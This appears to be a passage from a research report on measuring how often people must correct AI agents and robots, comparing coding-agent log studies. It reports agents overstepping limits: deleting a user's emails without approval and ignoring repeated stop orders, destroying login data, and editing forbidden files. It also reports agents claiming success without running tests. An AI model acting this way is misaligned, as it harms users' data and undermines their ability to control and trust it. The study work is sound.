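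A return can be high simply because the robots get very little help. In a simulated cube-turning task with a robot hand, one rule had a much higher return than the others early on because it led to almost no requests for help, but very few tasks were completed under it. In two walking tasks, ten supervisors gave the highest return even though larger groups completed more. As with neglect time, it makes sense to report the total work done as well.

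*Reward-DAgger* (2026) calculates the return separately for each round of learning, which shows whether the same human effort yields more as the robot improves. In its experiments, an expert who takes over keeps control until the attempt ends, so each attempt has at most one takeover.

### Intervention rates as robots improve

Robots now learn from corrections while doing useful work. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained a single policy on the experience of 16 two-armed robots, including people's interventions. The policy succeeded 95% of the time on average, on tasks such as restocking groceries. Several recent projects track how much help people give from one round to the next.

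In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a robot calls for help when a failure detector finds that it is straying too far from successful demonstrations. Over three rounds on four tasks, such as hanging up a mug and folding a towel, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, the system from *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), which needs a person watching all the time. ARMADA's rate started higher, partly because people had to help reset the scene after failures, so it also had further to fall. The rate also depends on the detector, because a failure without a warning brings no request for help. In one comparison on the mug task, the detector raised a warning in only 78% of failed attempts.

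"Intervention rate" can mean several things. *I3L* (2026) gives separate formulas for the number of takeovers per attempt, the share of time under human control, and the length of takeovers in seconds. If an operator steps in half as often but stays three times as long, the first number improves and the other two get worse. *I3L* also calculates a cumulative share over all rounds so far, which falls slowly because it still includes the early rounds after the robot has stopped needing help.

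A better robot can need more help if it gets harder work. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing where a robot starts each practice attempt. One picks starting positions at random, and the other, also called Mulligan, returns to positions where the robot has failed and adds ones it has rarely tried. With both methods, an operator stepped in when needed, and robot and operator together completed 98% of attempts.

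In a task of pressing a rope into two clips, the share of time under human control fell from 43.6% in the first round to 35.1% in the fifth with random starts, and from 44.2% to 39.3% with Mulligan. When the robots were tested alone after the fifth round, the one trained with Mulligan succeeded in 14 of 50 attempts and the other in 9. Human control probably fell less with Mulligan because that robot was practising on harder cases, not because it was learning more slowly. The same could happen with a coding agent if users give it harder tasks as they come to trust it.

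The human shares also exclude some of the operators' work. With Mulligan, operators sometimes demonstrated the whole task from the start, and these demonstrations made up 12 of the 100 attempts in the last round. A measure of the total human work in training would have to include them.

A takeover shows that the person was dissatisfied, but it is weaker evidence that the robot was wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, but their actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

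### Counting effort at a fixed quality

In some other fields, a person keeps correcting the result until it is good enough, and researchers count the corrections. Machine translation researchers use *HTER*, the human-targeted translation edit rate. A person repairs the machine's translation with as few changes as possible until it is fluent and has the right meaning. HTER is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the reference translation, which is usually the repaired version. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase. If the machine writes "The committee did approve the plan" and the person has to insert "not", HTER is 1/7, or about 0.14. That edit takes a second to type, but finding the error may require reading both texts carefully, so HTER measures how much needed repair better than it measures how hard the repair was.

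In interactive image segmentation, a person helps a program trace the outline of an object, such as a tumour in a scan. The person clicks on an area that the program has wrongly included or left out, and the program redraws the outline. Researchers count the clicks needed to reach a target overlap with the true outline, often 85% or 90%. They usually simulate the person by placing each click in the largest remaining error, and stop after 20 clicks. An image that still falls short counts as 20 clicks, which understates the effort it needs.

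Both measures count effort at a fixed quality of result. Operators in the *Mulligan* robot study similarly kept the completion rate near 98%, which makes their share of the work easier to interpret. HG-DAgger instead gave each method roughly the same number of labels and compared how well each one drove. Return on human effort lets both quality and effort vary, and divides quality by effort.

The librarian's 20 minutes of correction don't correspond to a fixed level of quality, because two features were accepted untested. If both contain bugs and a colleague later spends 15 minutes finding and fixing them, the correction takes 35 minutes in total. An agent that needed 25 minutes of correction and left no bugs would look worse in the log but would have taken less human time.

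### Corrections that don't change the model

A robot in these experiments learns from a correction by retraining, which changes its *weights*, the numbers in its neural network that determine how it acts. Most language-model agents have fixed weights during a session. A correction to such an agent is text added to its *context*, which is everything the model can read when it chooses its next step. The correction lasts only while it remains in the context or in a saved file that the agent reads again later.

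An instruction such as "Never edit the migration files" can take effect immediately and cover every migration file, whereas the self-driving car needed thousands of labels and a new round of training. But an agent that follows the rule throughout one session may start the next without it, unless someone has saved it. If corrections become rarer from one session to the next, the cause could be a saved file, a newer model, or a user who has learned to write clearer instructions.

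A falling intervention rate across training rounds is some evidence that a robot has learned. But an agent within one session does not always follow a correction that is still in its context, so it is better to track each standing instruction separately and check whether the agent follows it the next time it applies.

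## Finding and counting corrections in agent session logs

We have to find the corrections in a log before we can check whether they hold. A robot's log shows when someone took the controls, but a software agent's log is mostly text, so someone has to decide which messages are corrections. Reasonable people decide differently, and two studies that share thousands of sessions reported correction rates that differ about ninefold.

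### Splitting a log into turns

The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save a log of every session by default. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) collected 4,265 of these logs from 43 developers. A log contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, every tool call (such as a command or a file edit) with its result, and settings such as the permission mode. Each entry has a timestamp.

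The simplest method is to start a new turn at each user message, but some entries that look like user messages come from software. Baumann and colleagues removed data that seemed to come from bots and, for one analysis, also removed automatic notices and messages from other agents. A notice that the user stopped the agent should count as an interruption, not as a message.

Users can also type while the agent is working. The software then delivers the message along with the result of the agent's next tool call, so Zhu and colleagues count that step as the agent's own continuation. A script that checks only between turns would miss a message like "not that folder" typed halfway through a long job. Such a message is an intervention, and we can count it in the turn when it arrived.

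A saved log may not match a session. People sometimes reopen an old conversation for an unrelated task, or start a new conversation partway through a task. One could split logs at gaps of, say, an hour, and join logs that continue the same task. Any such rule is somewhat arbitrary, so the count is worth repeating with a different gap to see whether the result changes.

The opening message can't be a correction, since the agent hasn't done anything yet. At least half of the sessions in TraceLab contained no more than one request, so including opening messages in the denominator can lower a correction rate a lot. The difference is small in the librarian's session, where five corrections are 25% of all 20 messages and 26% of the 19 that follow the opening message.

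### Labelling the messages

By September 2026, SWE-chat had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories (shared folders that each hold a project's code). A language model labels every message that isn't an interruption as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. Baumann and colleagues call the first three *pushback*.

The model reads the whole conversation up to the message, because the same words can mean different things depending on what came before. In a session that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, and the developer replied that they wanted the whole presentation in landscape. That reply looks like a new request on its own, but the agent's earlier change makes it clear that the developer was correcting a mistake.

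Labelling rules also need to cover doubtful cases. Baumann and colleagues tell their model to lean towards pushback if a message contains words like "undo", "wrong" or "broken", and away from it if the message reads like an ordinary next step. The word rule probably catches some real but mildly worded complaints. It could also mislabel "Why is the total wrong in last month's report?" as pushback when the mistake predates the agent's work.

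*The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses a more detailed scheme. The labeller records how confident they are and whether the user criticised the work openly or only implied criticism, for example by restating a requirement or giving shorter and shorter replies. The labeller also gives each negative message one reason from a ranked list: execution errors, misunderstandings, omissions, doing too much, inefficiency and poor communication. If a user complains that the agent broke the login page and rewrote three files nobody had mentioned, only the execution error is counted, because it ranks higher. The ranking makes labels more consistent, but it will understate how often agents do too much.

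Confidence ratings seem worth copying, because they let a researcher report the count with and without the doubtful cases. Kim and colleagues instead define pushback more narrowly, leaving out answers to the agent's questions and information the agent could not have had, which brings their count closer to the number of agent faults. To calculate how often a fault recurs, the labeller also has to note which standing instruction each correction concerns, and none of these schemes includes that step.

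### Checking the labels against people

Baumann and colleagues checked their labels in three stages. Two of them refined the written rules on ten messages until they agreed on every label. They then labelled 90 more messages separately. Finally they discussed their disagreements, which gave them 100 agreed labels for testing language models.

On the 90 messages, the two people chose the same one of the four labels 89% of the time. They agreed 94% of the time on the simpler question of whether a message was pushback at all. Two people who guessed would also agree sometimes, so Baumann and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

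κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the simpler question, chance agreement was about 50%, so κ = (0.944 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.89. For the four labels, κ was 0.83. Both values are high, but these two people had worked out the rules together, so people who hadn't might agree less.

The language model that labelled the full dataset did worse, matching the agreed label for 67% of the messages when it chose among four labels and 79% when it chose between two. A stronger model scored 74% and 83%, but Baumann and colleagues chose the cheaper model because the labeller has to reread the conversation for every message.

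At 79% accuracy, the total could be far off. In the September release, the model labelled 45.7% of prompts as pushback. If all its errors were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%, and if they were all misses, it would be about 67%. If the model was equally likely to mislabel either kind of prompt, the true rate would be about 43%. The extremes are unlikely because errors usually occur in both directions and partly cancel. But a difference of a few percentage points between two groups of sessions could easily come from labelling errors, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

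### How often users push back in SWE-chat

In the September release, Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, for a combined 50.2%. The combined figure was 44% in the April release, which had about 6,000 sessions. The increase probably comes from which sessions Baumann and colleagues included or how they labelled them, rather than from agents getting worse, because the rates within the September data stayed fairly level from January to September.

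The rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all of the code, some of it or none. It varied much more with the type of work, reaching 74% for user interfaces. Perhaps people object more to interfaces because they can see a misplaced button at a glance, whereas a flaw in a database query may go unnoticed for months.

Some interruptions stop a mistake before it reaches the code. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and prepare to carry it out, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. A count of corrections to finished work would miss these interruptions.

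SWE-chat also misses some of the worst sessions. The logging tool publishes a log only when the developer saves some of the resulting code, so it publishes no log if the developer throws all the code away. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much this could affect their success score, which a language model gives each session on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 73.2. If 10% of all sessions were missing and would have scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. It would fall to 58.6 if 20% were missing and to 51.2 if 30% were.

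Nobody has a similar estimate for pushback, and even the direction is uncertain. Users who give up have often complained several times first, but some close the window without complaining. The success score can't resolve this because the model that assigns it is told to consider whether the user had to repeat corrections or "fight the agent", so sessions with many corrections will tend to get low scores.

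### Counting episodes instead of messages

Tang and colleagues, in their study of May 2026, count *episodes*. An episode is one breakdown between developer and agent, however many messages the developer spends on it. They combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had exported with SpecStory, another logging tool, for a total of 20,574. They found the episodes in two stages:

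1. A language model reads a whole session and writes a record of each breakdown, with quotations from the log. It records a breakdown only if the developer visibly objected.
2. The model then reads each record again and discards it if the quotations don't support the claim.

The second stage kept 16,118 of 29,896 records, or 53.9%. In 42% of the discarded records, the language model had mostly applied its own standards for agent behavior, although the developer hadn't complained. In the other 58%, it had assumed something that the log couldn't show. For example, it recorded that an agent had never run a command, even though the chat transcript didn't include commands.

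Two people then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them to be genuine, a share called the *precision*. They also read 30 whole sessions and rated how completely the model had found the episodes, giving an average of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. The strict second stage seems justified. When Tang and colleagues removed its detailed list of reasons for discarding a record, the share of records kept rose from 56% to 74%, but 27 of 30 newly kept records were false. The choice of model mattered less, since a model from another company found 362 episodes in 500 sessions where the original had found 340.

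Agents fixed the problem only after an objection in 91.49% of visible resolutions, but the log showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. Much of this finding also follows from the definition of an episode, which requires an objection. If an agent notices and repairs its own mistake before the developer says anything, the repair isn't counted.

Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per turn in code editors and 0.051 on the command line, where developers type requests into a text window and tend to hand over larger jobs. This difference does not show that command-line agents are more than twice as good, because the two groups used different agents for different work. Developers probably also make more silent repairs in editors, where the code is already open, which would make the editor rate too low.

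### Why the two rates differ ninefold

About 70% of the command-line sessions that Tang and colleagues studied came from SWE-chat. Yet they found 0.051 episodes per turn, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback after 45.7% of prompts, about nine times the rate. The two teams used different releases of SWE-chat, but that explains little of the difference. In the April release, users pushed back in 39% of turns, not counting interruptions, which is still almost eight times the rate Tang and colleagues found.

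One reason is the unit being counted. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent changed the settings of a login system in a way that destroyed user data, and then set out to do it again. The developer objected at turn 21 and again at turn 23, which counts as two pushback messages but one episode.

The definitions also differ. Baumann and colleagues include changes of mind and any complaint, however small. Tang and colleagues include only cases where the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or visibly meant, and where this materially held up the work.

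Tang and colleagues were also much stricter about doubtful cases. They told their model to prefer a few well-supported episodes to a long list, and then, in a second stage, discarded almost half of what it found. Restoring the command-line records removed in that stage raises the rate from 0.051 to about 0.096 per turn and shrinks the gap from ninefold to about fivefold.

Reading across several turns can also add episodes that a message-by-message count would miss. One developer asked whether a web page could have pagination, meaning numbered pages to click through. The agent built a page that scrolls endlessly, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. Baumann and colleagues' rules normally treat questions as ordinary progress, but Tang and colleagues count this one as part of an episode in which the agent misread the request. Such cases narrow the gap, so the other differences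 must more than offset them.

The librarian's session would also get different rates under the two sets of rules. By Baumann and colleagues' rules, it has six pushback messages in 20 (30%), because the change of mind at turn 14 counts along with the five corrections. By Tang and colleagues' rules, it could have as few as two episodes (10%), one for the migration files and one for the tests.

The message count is the better starting point for measuring a person's burden, provided that changes of mind are excluded. The librarian had to write about the migration files three times, and each message took time. Episodes are better for counting how many different things went wrong. The two kinds of rate aren't comparable. A company that compared the message rate from its own logs with the episode rate of 0.051 would wrongly conclude that its agent performed very badly.

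### Choosing a denominator

Two researchers can agree on what a correction is and still get different correction rates if they divide the number of corrections by different quantities. The table shows the resulting rates for the librarian's five corrections.

| Corrections per | Sample session | What could lower the figure without a better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.25 | Doing the same work in more, shorter turns |
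| Hour | 2.5 | A slower agent, or a long lunch |
| Session | 5 | Starting a new session more often |
| Completed task | 5 for the whole system, or 1.25 for each of four features | Dividing the work into smaller tasks |

The four features are the "reserve" button, the page of reservations, the weekly staff list and the button for cancelling.

The correction rate per turn measures how likely the user's next message is to be a correction, but it ignores the length of turns, which can last 20 seconds or an hour. If one agent finishes a job in a single long turn with one correction, and another takes ten short turns with two, the first has a rate of 1 and the second 0.2, even though the first agent's user made fewer corrections.

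A rate per hour needs a rule for breaks. When Baumann and colleagues calculate session length, they leave out any period of more than two minutes in which neither the user nor the agent did anything. This excludes lunch breaks, but it also excludes the ten minutes a careful user spends reading the agent's changes, which is some of the most important time in the session for measuring burden.

A rate per session depends heavily on a few very long sessions. In TraceLab, the average session had 9.2 requests, the median session had one, and one session in a hundred had 137 or more. The rate also depends on whether we combine the sessions before dividing. If nine sessions have one message each and no corrections, and a tenth has 91 messages and 45 corrections, dividing all the corrections by all the messages gives 45%, while averaging the ten sessions' rates gives about 5%. The first method gives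 every message equal weight and the second gives every session equal weight, and it isn't always clear which one was used for a published rate.

Most people want to know how much correcting it takes to get a job done, and corrections per completed task comes closest to measuring that. Someone has to decide what counts as a task and whether it is finished. The result also depends on how failed tasks are handled. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the figure covers six months.

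OpenAI's figure leaves out failed tasks, including any that someone abandoned after twenty corrections. It also treats a task with one intervention the same as a task with ten. A better version would divide the total corrections on all tasks by the number of tasks completed. If an agent completes eight tasks with one correction each and fails two more after ten corrections each, the total is 28 corrections, or 3.5 per completed task, compared with 1 if only the completed tasks are counted.

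### When a higher rate means closer supervision

A fall in the correction rate is not always progress. Anthropic has published one figure that is consistent with progress and another that isn't.

The first concerns its own staff, whose average number of interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success makes the fall in interventions more convincing, because there would be no obvious reason for it if the staff had merely stopped paying attention. The evidence is not conclusive, because Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. The average would also fall if sessions got shorter.

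People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without asking for permission. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions.

Anthropic attributes the increase to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, part of the increase is supervision that used to happen at permission prompts, and a fair comparison would have to include the prompts that beginners refused.

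Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The study also compares different people. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February 2026 was averaging about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have interrupted it more from the start.

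The underlying problem is that a correction needs both a fault and a person who notices it and says so:

corrections = violations × share noticed × share of those that the person mentions

If the librarian had also noticed the untested work at turns 15 and 19, they would have made seven corrections instead of five. The correction rate would have risen from 25% to 35% of turns, even though the agent would have been the same and the library would have been better off.

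We therefore can't tell from an interruption rate alone whether an agent has become worse or its users have become more careful. We also need a separate measure of the agent's faults. Anthropic has a rough one for its staff, the success rate, but reports nothing similar for beginners and experienced users.

### Adjusting for the user and the task

Some people complain more than others, and some work goes wrong more often. If careful users prefer one agent, or people save their hardest problems for it, that agent will get more corrections than it would if all agents had the same users and tasks.

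Both effects seem to be substantial. In SWE-chat, users push back more when they ask the agent to write code than when they ask it to explain or test code. Anthropic likewise found more interruptions on more complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by the user's style, such as "expert nitpicker" for someone who keeps making precise corrections towards a stable goal. A user's style in a given session matched their most common style about 75% of the time, so users are fairly consistent. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that more expert users got more work out of the agent per instruction, which would affect any rate per turn.

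The simplest adjustment is to compare agents on the same mix of tasks. In this invented example, people give agent A mostly easy work and agent B mostly hard work:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy turns | 80 corrections in 800 (10%) | 16 corrections in 200 (8%) |
| Hard turns | 80 corrections in 200 (40%) | 280 corrections in 800 (35%) |
| All turns | 16% | 30% |
| Half easy, half hard | 25% | 21.5% |

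Agent B needs fewer corrections than the other agent on both easy and hard work, but almost twice as many overall. In the last row, where both agents have the same mix of easy and hard work, B needs fewer corrections.

Tang and colleagues found that the number of episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn, made up a growing share of their data. Some of the improvement could therefore come from that shift rather than from better agents.

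With many users and many kinds of task, a table like this gets too large, and researchers would usually fit a statistical model instead. A common choice is:

log(expected corrections) = log(turns) + user + task + agent

Each of the last three terms is a number that the software estimates from the data. A demanding user has a high number, and so does a difficult kind of task. If agent B's number is 0.22 lower than agent A's, then B draws about 20% fewer corrections per turn from the same user on the same kind of work, because e^(−0.22) ≈ 0.80. The data can separate a bad agent from a demanding user only if enough people have used more than one agent. Sessions in the same repository tend to share faults, so a thousand sessions from ten repositories contain less information than a thousand sessions that each come from a different repository.

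We should be careful not to adjust for things the agent itself causes. A poor agent makes sessions longer and users more irritable, so comparing it only with other agents' sessions that were also long and had irritable users removes part of the difference we are trying to measure.

Another approach is to give different agents the same task. Kim and colleagues replay recorded sessions with new agents and a simulated user, and score each replay as follows:

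adjusted success = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

Here *s* is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, n_real is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and n_sim is the number the simulated user sent. Suppose the agent meets 80% of the goals, the real user sent five messages, and the simulated user sends eight. The score is 0.8 × 6/9 = 0.53. If the simulated user sends only three, the score is 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2.

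This adjusts for both the task and the user, since every agent faces the same ones. But the formula counts all messages, so answering a sensible question lowers the score as much as correcting a blunder. The simulated user also adds messages that have nothing to do with the agent's faults. In about half of the replays that Kim and colleagues checked, it asked at least once for extra work that the real user had never wanted.

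### Agents outside programming

Almost all of these numbers come from programmers. The largest source on other kinds of work is Arena, a company that lets people use AI agents on its website and ranks the models behind them. In one week, users gave these agents 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research, 10.6% planning and brainstorming, 9.1% creating documents, and 8.9% debugging.

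Arena accounts for differences in users and tasks by assigning a model to each session at random. With enough sessions, every model gets a similar mix of fussy users and hard tasks. A model's score on any measure is its average result compared with the average across all models, and it needs no statistical adjustment for the user.

Arena now combines four measures into its main ranking. One is *steerability*, the share of a user's corrections that lead to a fix the user accepts. A correction counts as unsuccessful if the user rejects the fix or gives up.

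Steerability measures whether corrections work, not how many a person has to make. An agent that makes twenty mistakes and fixes each one when told has perfect steerability, but it would be exhausting to use. Steerability is also harder to compare fairly between models than the other measures, even with random assignment. Random assignment gives each model a similar mix of sessions, but steerability includes only the sessions in which the user made a correction. If a strong model goes wrong only on the hardest tasks, all its corrections come from those tasks, and its steerability could look worse than that of a model that also makes simple mistakes.

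*Computer Agent Arena* uses 2,201 user votes to compare 12 agents that operate ordinary computer programs. The ranking was very different from the one on standard tests. People mostly preferred the agent that got the task right, but when two agents completed about the same amount, they favoured agents that interacted with the user and corrected their own mistakes. This suggests that people care about the effort an agent demands from them, although the votes don't measure that effort.

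Neither project reports a rate of corrections per turn or per task to compare with the 46% from SWE-chat. Even if one did, a lower rate outside programming would be hard to interpret. As Anthropic points out, software is unusually easy to check, because a person can run it and see whether it works. Checking a legal argument or a medical summary may take as much expertise as writing it. An agent in those fields could receive few corrections simply because its users can't easily see its mistakes.

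## How often the same correction must be repeated

The librarian had to tell the agent three times to leave the migration files alone. Users expect to correct an agent occasionally, but a correction they have to repeat has had little effect. There are two ways to measure repetition, and they can give opposite impressions of the same agent.

### Re-correction share and recurrence rate

A *re-correction* is a correction of a fault that the person has already corrected in the same session. The *re-correction share* is the number of re-corrections divided by the total number of corrections. In the sample session, the corrections at turns 6, 9 and 13 repeat earlier ones, so the share is 3 of 5, or 60%.

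The *recurrence rate* of an instruction is the number of times the agent violated it after the first correction, divided by the number of times the instruction applied after that correction. The librarian first corrected the agent on instruction A (leave the migration files alone) at turn 3, and the instruction applied five more times. The first correction on instruction B (run the tests before reporting success) came at turn 5, and that instruction applied four more times.

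| Instruction | Later opportunities | Violations noticed | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 (40%) | 2 (40%) |
| B | 4 | 1 (25%) | 3 (75%) |
| Both | 9 | 3 (33%) | 5 (56%) |

After being corrected, the agent broke B almost twice as often as A, although it seemed to follow B better judging by what the librarian noticed. To find the true rate, someone has to check the turns in which the person didn't complain.

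A standard 95% confidence interval around 5 of 9 opportunities runs from about 27% to 81%, so a useful estimate needs many sessions.

The recurrence rate needs a baseline too. An instruction enters the calculation only after the agent has broken it, so the agent's record will tend to improve afterwards even if the correction did nothing. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) measured such a baseline for coding agents that write insecure code. They showed agents the security tests their code had failed and asked for a fix, which succeeded 86% of the time. Later they set another task that invited the same type of weakness. In a new session, the agents repeated the weakness in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the first task. The correction had therefore made almost no difference, though the 26.7% rate alone would have made it look fairly successful.

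### When the re-correction share misleads

If each fault gets at least one correction, the re-correction share equals 1 − (different faults / corrections). Opportunities don't appear in this formula, which causes trouble when they are very few or very many. Suppose three agents each receive one correction about the same rule, and their users notice every later violation:

| Agent | Later opportunities | Later violations | Re-correction share | Recurrence rate |
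|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| R | 100 | 3 | 75% | 3% |

Agent R has the highest re-correction share, although it followed the rule 97 times out of 100. Agent P has a perfect share because the rule never applied again.

New mistakes also lower the share. If the librarian's agent had made five more unrelated mistakes, each corrected once, the share would have fallen from 60% to 30%, even though the librarian would have made twice as many corrections.

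The share still helps describe the person's experience. At four minutes per correction, the librarian spent 12 of the 20 minutes repeating themselves. The recurrence rate is the better measure of whether the agent retains corrections.

### Deciding whether two corrections concern the same fault

Both measures depend on which corrections we treat as repeats. We could match them by their wording, by the cause of the fault, or by the instruction the agent broke.

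Wording is the least reliable way to tell whether two corrections are the same. "Put that file back" could refer to a migration file at one turn and a photograph at another, and "leave the database scripts to my colleague" may repeat an earlier complaint in different words.

Matching by cause is more informative but harder. At turns 2 and 12, the librarian's agent edited a migration file to build a new feature. At turn 5, it did so to fix a failing test. If we treat the two causes as separate faults, the correction at turn 6 is no longer a repeat, and the re-correction share falls from 60% to 40%. But people often disagree about causes. When two researchers working with Tang and colleagues labelled 100 episodes separately, they agreed on the cause in 65% of them and on the type of fault in 79%.

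Matching by instruction is usually the best choice for measuring burden, since the librarian had to enforce the same rule at turn 6 whatever the agent's reason for breaking it. Some cases are borderline. For example, the agent might leave the migration files alone but change the database directly with a command, which obeys the wording of instruction A but defeats its purpose. One reasonable test is whether a careful colleague who had heard the earlier correction would have known not to do this. Here they probably would, so the next complaint counts as a re-correction. A researcher could report the result with and without such cases.

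A language model can do the matching in three steps:

1. List the standing instructions, quoting the message in which the person gave each one.
2. Match each correction to an instruction on the list, or mark it as new.
3. For every later turn, mark each instruction as followed, violated or not applicable.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used models for tasks much like the first and third steps. The models extracted 269 user instructions from 44 SWE-chat sessions and judged whether the agent's later summaries of its work had kept them. A second judge model, from another company, agreed with the first on 89% of the instructions. Cohen's kappa was only 0.68, because most instructions survived and the judges would often have agreed by chance. The two judges found that the summaries had lost 19% and 24.5% of the instructions.

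Two models can make the same mistakes, so people should also check a sample of their judgments. The sample should include pairs of corrections that the model treated as different, because missed matches hide repeated corrections and make an agent look better. The choice of judge also matters. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people checked two models' explanations of why an AI had failed to use feedback. One model agreed with the people 96% of the time and the other 78%.

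### Corrections applied too narrowly

Logs show an agent's repeated faults more clearly than their causes. Tang and colleagues attributed 4% of their episodes to lost context and 2% to a default habit that overrode an explicit instruction. They put many more in a residual category for failures to follow a clear instruction, which doesn't explain why those agents failed. Experiments can separate the causes better.

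One cause is that the agent treats a general lesson as a remark about a single task. In some of the tests by Guo and colleagues, the agent's fix stayed in the conversation during the next task. This made the agent less likely to repeat the weakness on a variant of the same task (14% of attempts, against a baseline of 37%), but not on a different problem with the same type of weakness (20%, against a baseline of 18%).

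The failed tests didn't name the weakness, so the agents had to work out the general lesson. A user who writes "put that file back" leaves the agent with the same problem. But very general rules don't help much either. Giving the agents all 218 principles from a published guide to secure coding lowered the rate only from 27.5% to 24.2%, which could be chance. Rewriting the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand lowered it to 16.7%. So the librarian might do best with a correction like "Don't edit any file in the migrations folder, even to fix a failing test."

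### Rules crowded out by a long context

An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran scripted sessions in which an agent investigated a website fault. At turn 2 the agent read three requirements for the format of its replies, such as including the incident number, and five prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. With 20 extra tool descriptions in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of sessions at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time.

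The required number may have lasted because every earlier reply contained it as a reminder, while a reply without bullet points contains no reminder to avoid them. Whatever the reason, an average over all eight rules would hide the decline, so it makes sense to report prohibitions and requirements separately.

Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. Across the models, however, failures rose with the amount of text in the context, while the number of turns made no clear difference. Ten turns that each produce pages of test output may therefore cause more failures than thirty short ones. *SEQUOR* (2026) found a similar decline in rule-following in ordinary conversations, even with a single rule, and a larger decline when users added several rules over time.

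The agent's own earlier mistakes also stay in its context. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 tasks into small pieces of information and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole task at once. When they received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the splitting itself caused little of the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early, and keep building on that answer after new information had contradicted it.

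Repeating at each turn everything the user had revealed so far helped only a little, raising GPT-4o's score from 59% to 65%, compared with 93% when it was given the whole task at once. These were 2025 models, and the user's messages added details rather than correcting mistakes. But if an agent relies this heavily on its own earlier answers, a one-line correction from the user may not outweigh several pages of its own faulty work.

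Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because of a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than a lack of capability. If they are right, clearer messages should reduce repeated corrections even without a better model.

### Rules dropped from a summary

When the context is nearly full, most agent software has a model summarise the work so far, deletes the original messages, and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. The summary may leave out a rule the user gave.

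Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without asking. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

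Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the computer and shut it down. Two of her three orders to stop were re-corrections, a share of 67%. We can't calculate a recurrence rate by turn, because the agent never finished the turn in which it started deleting. For a runaway agent like this, it makes more sense to count each deletion command as an opportunity. We also don't know whether her messages reached the model while it was working, so the failure to stop may have had a different cause from the lost instruction.

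Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times with a different model. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it.

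Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued partly because a summary can also misstate the task. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional email. Someone who corrects an agent after compaction may therefore need to restate the goal as well as the rule.

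Summaries of real coding sessions drop fewer rules, but the ones they drop tend to be the kind the librarian gave. In the SWE-chat sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. "Run the tests before reporting success" is an instruction about how to work, and "do not edit the migration files" is one about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by reading its own files, but those files don't record what the user told it not to touch.

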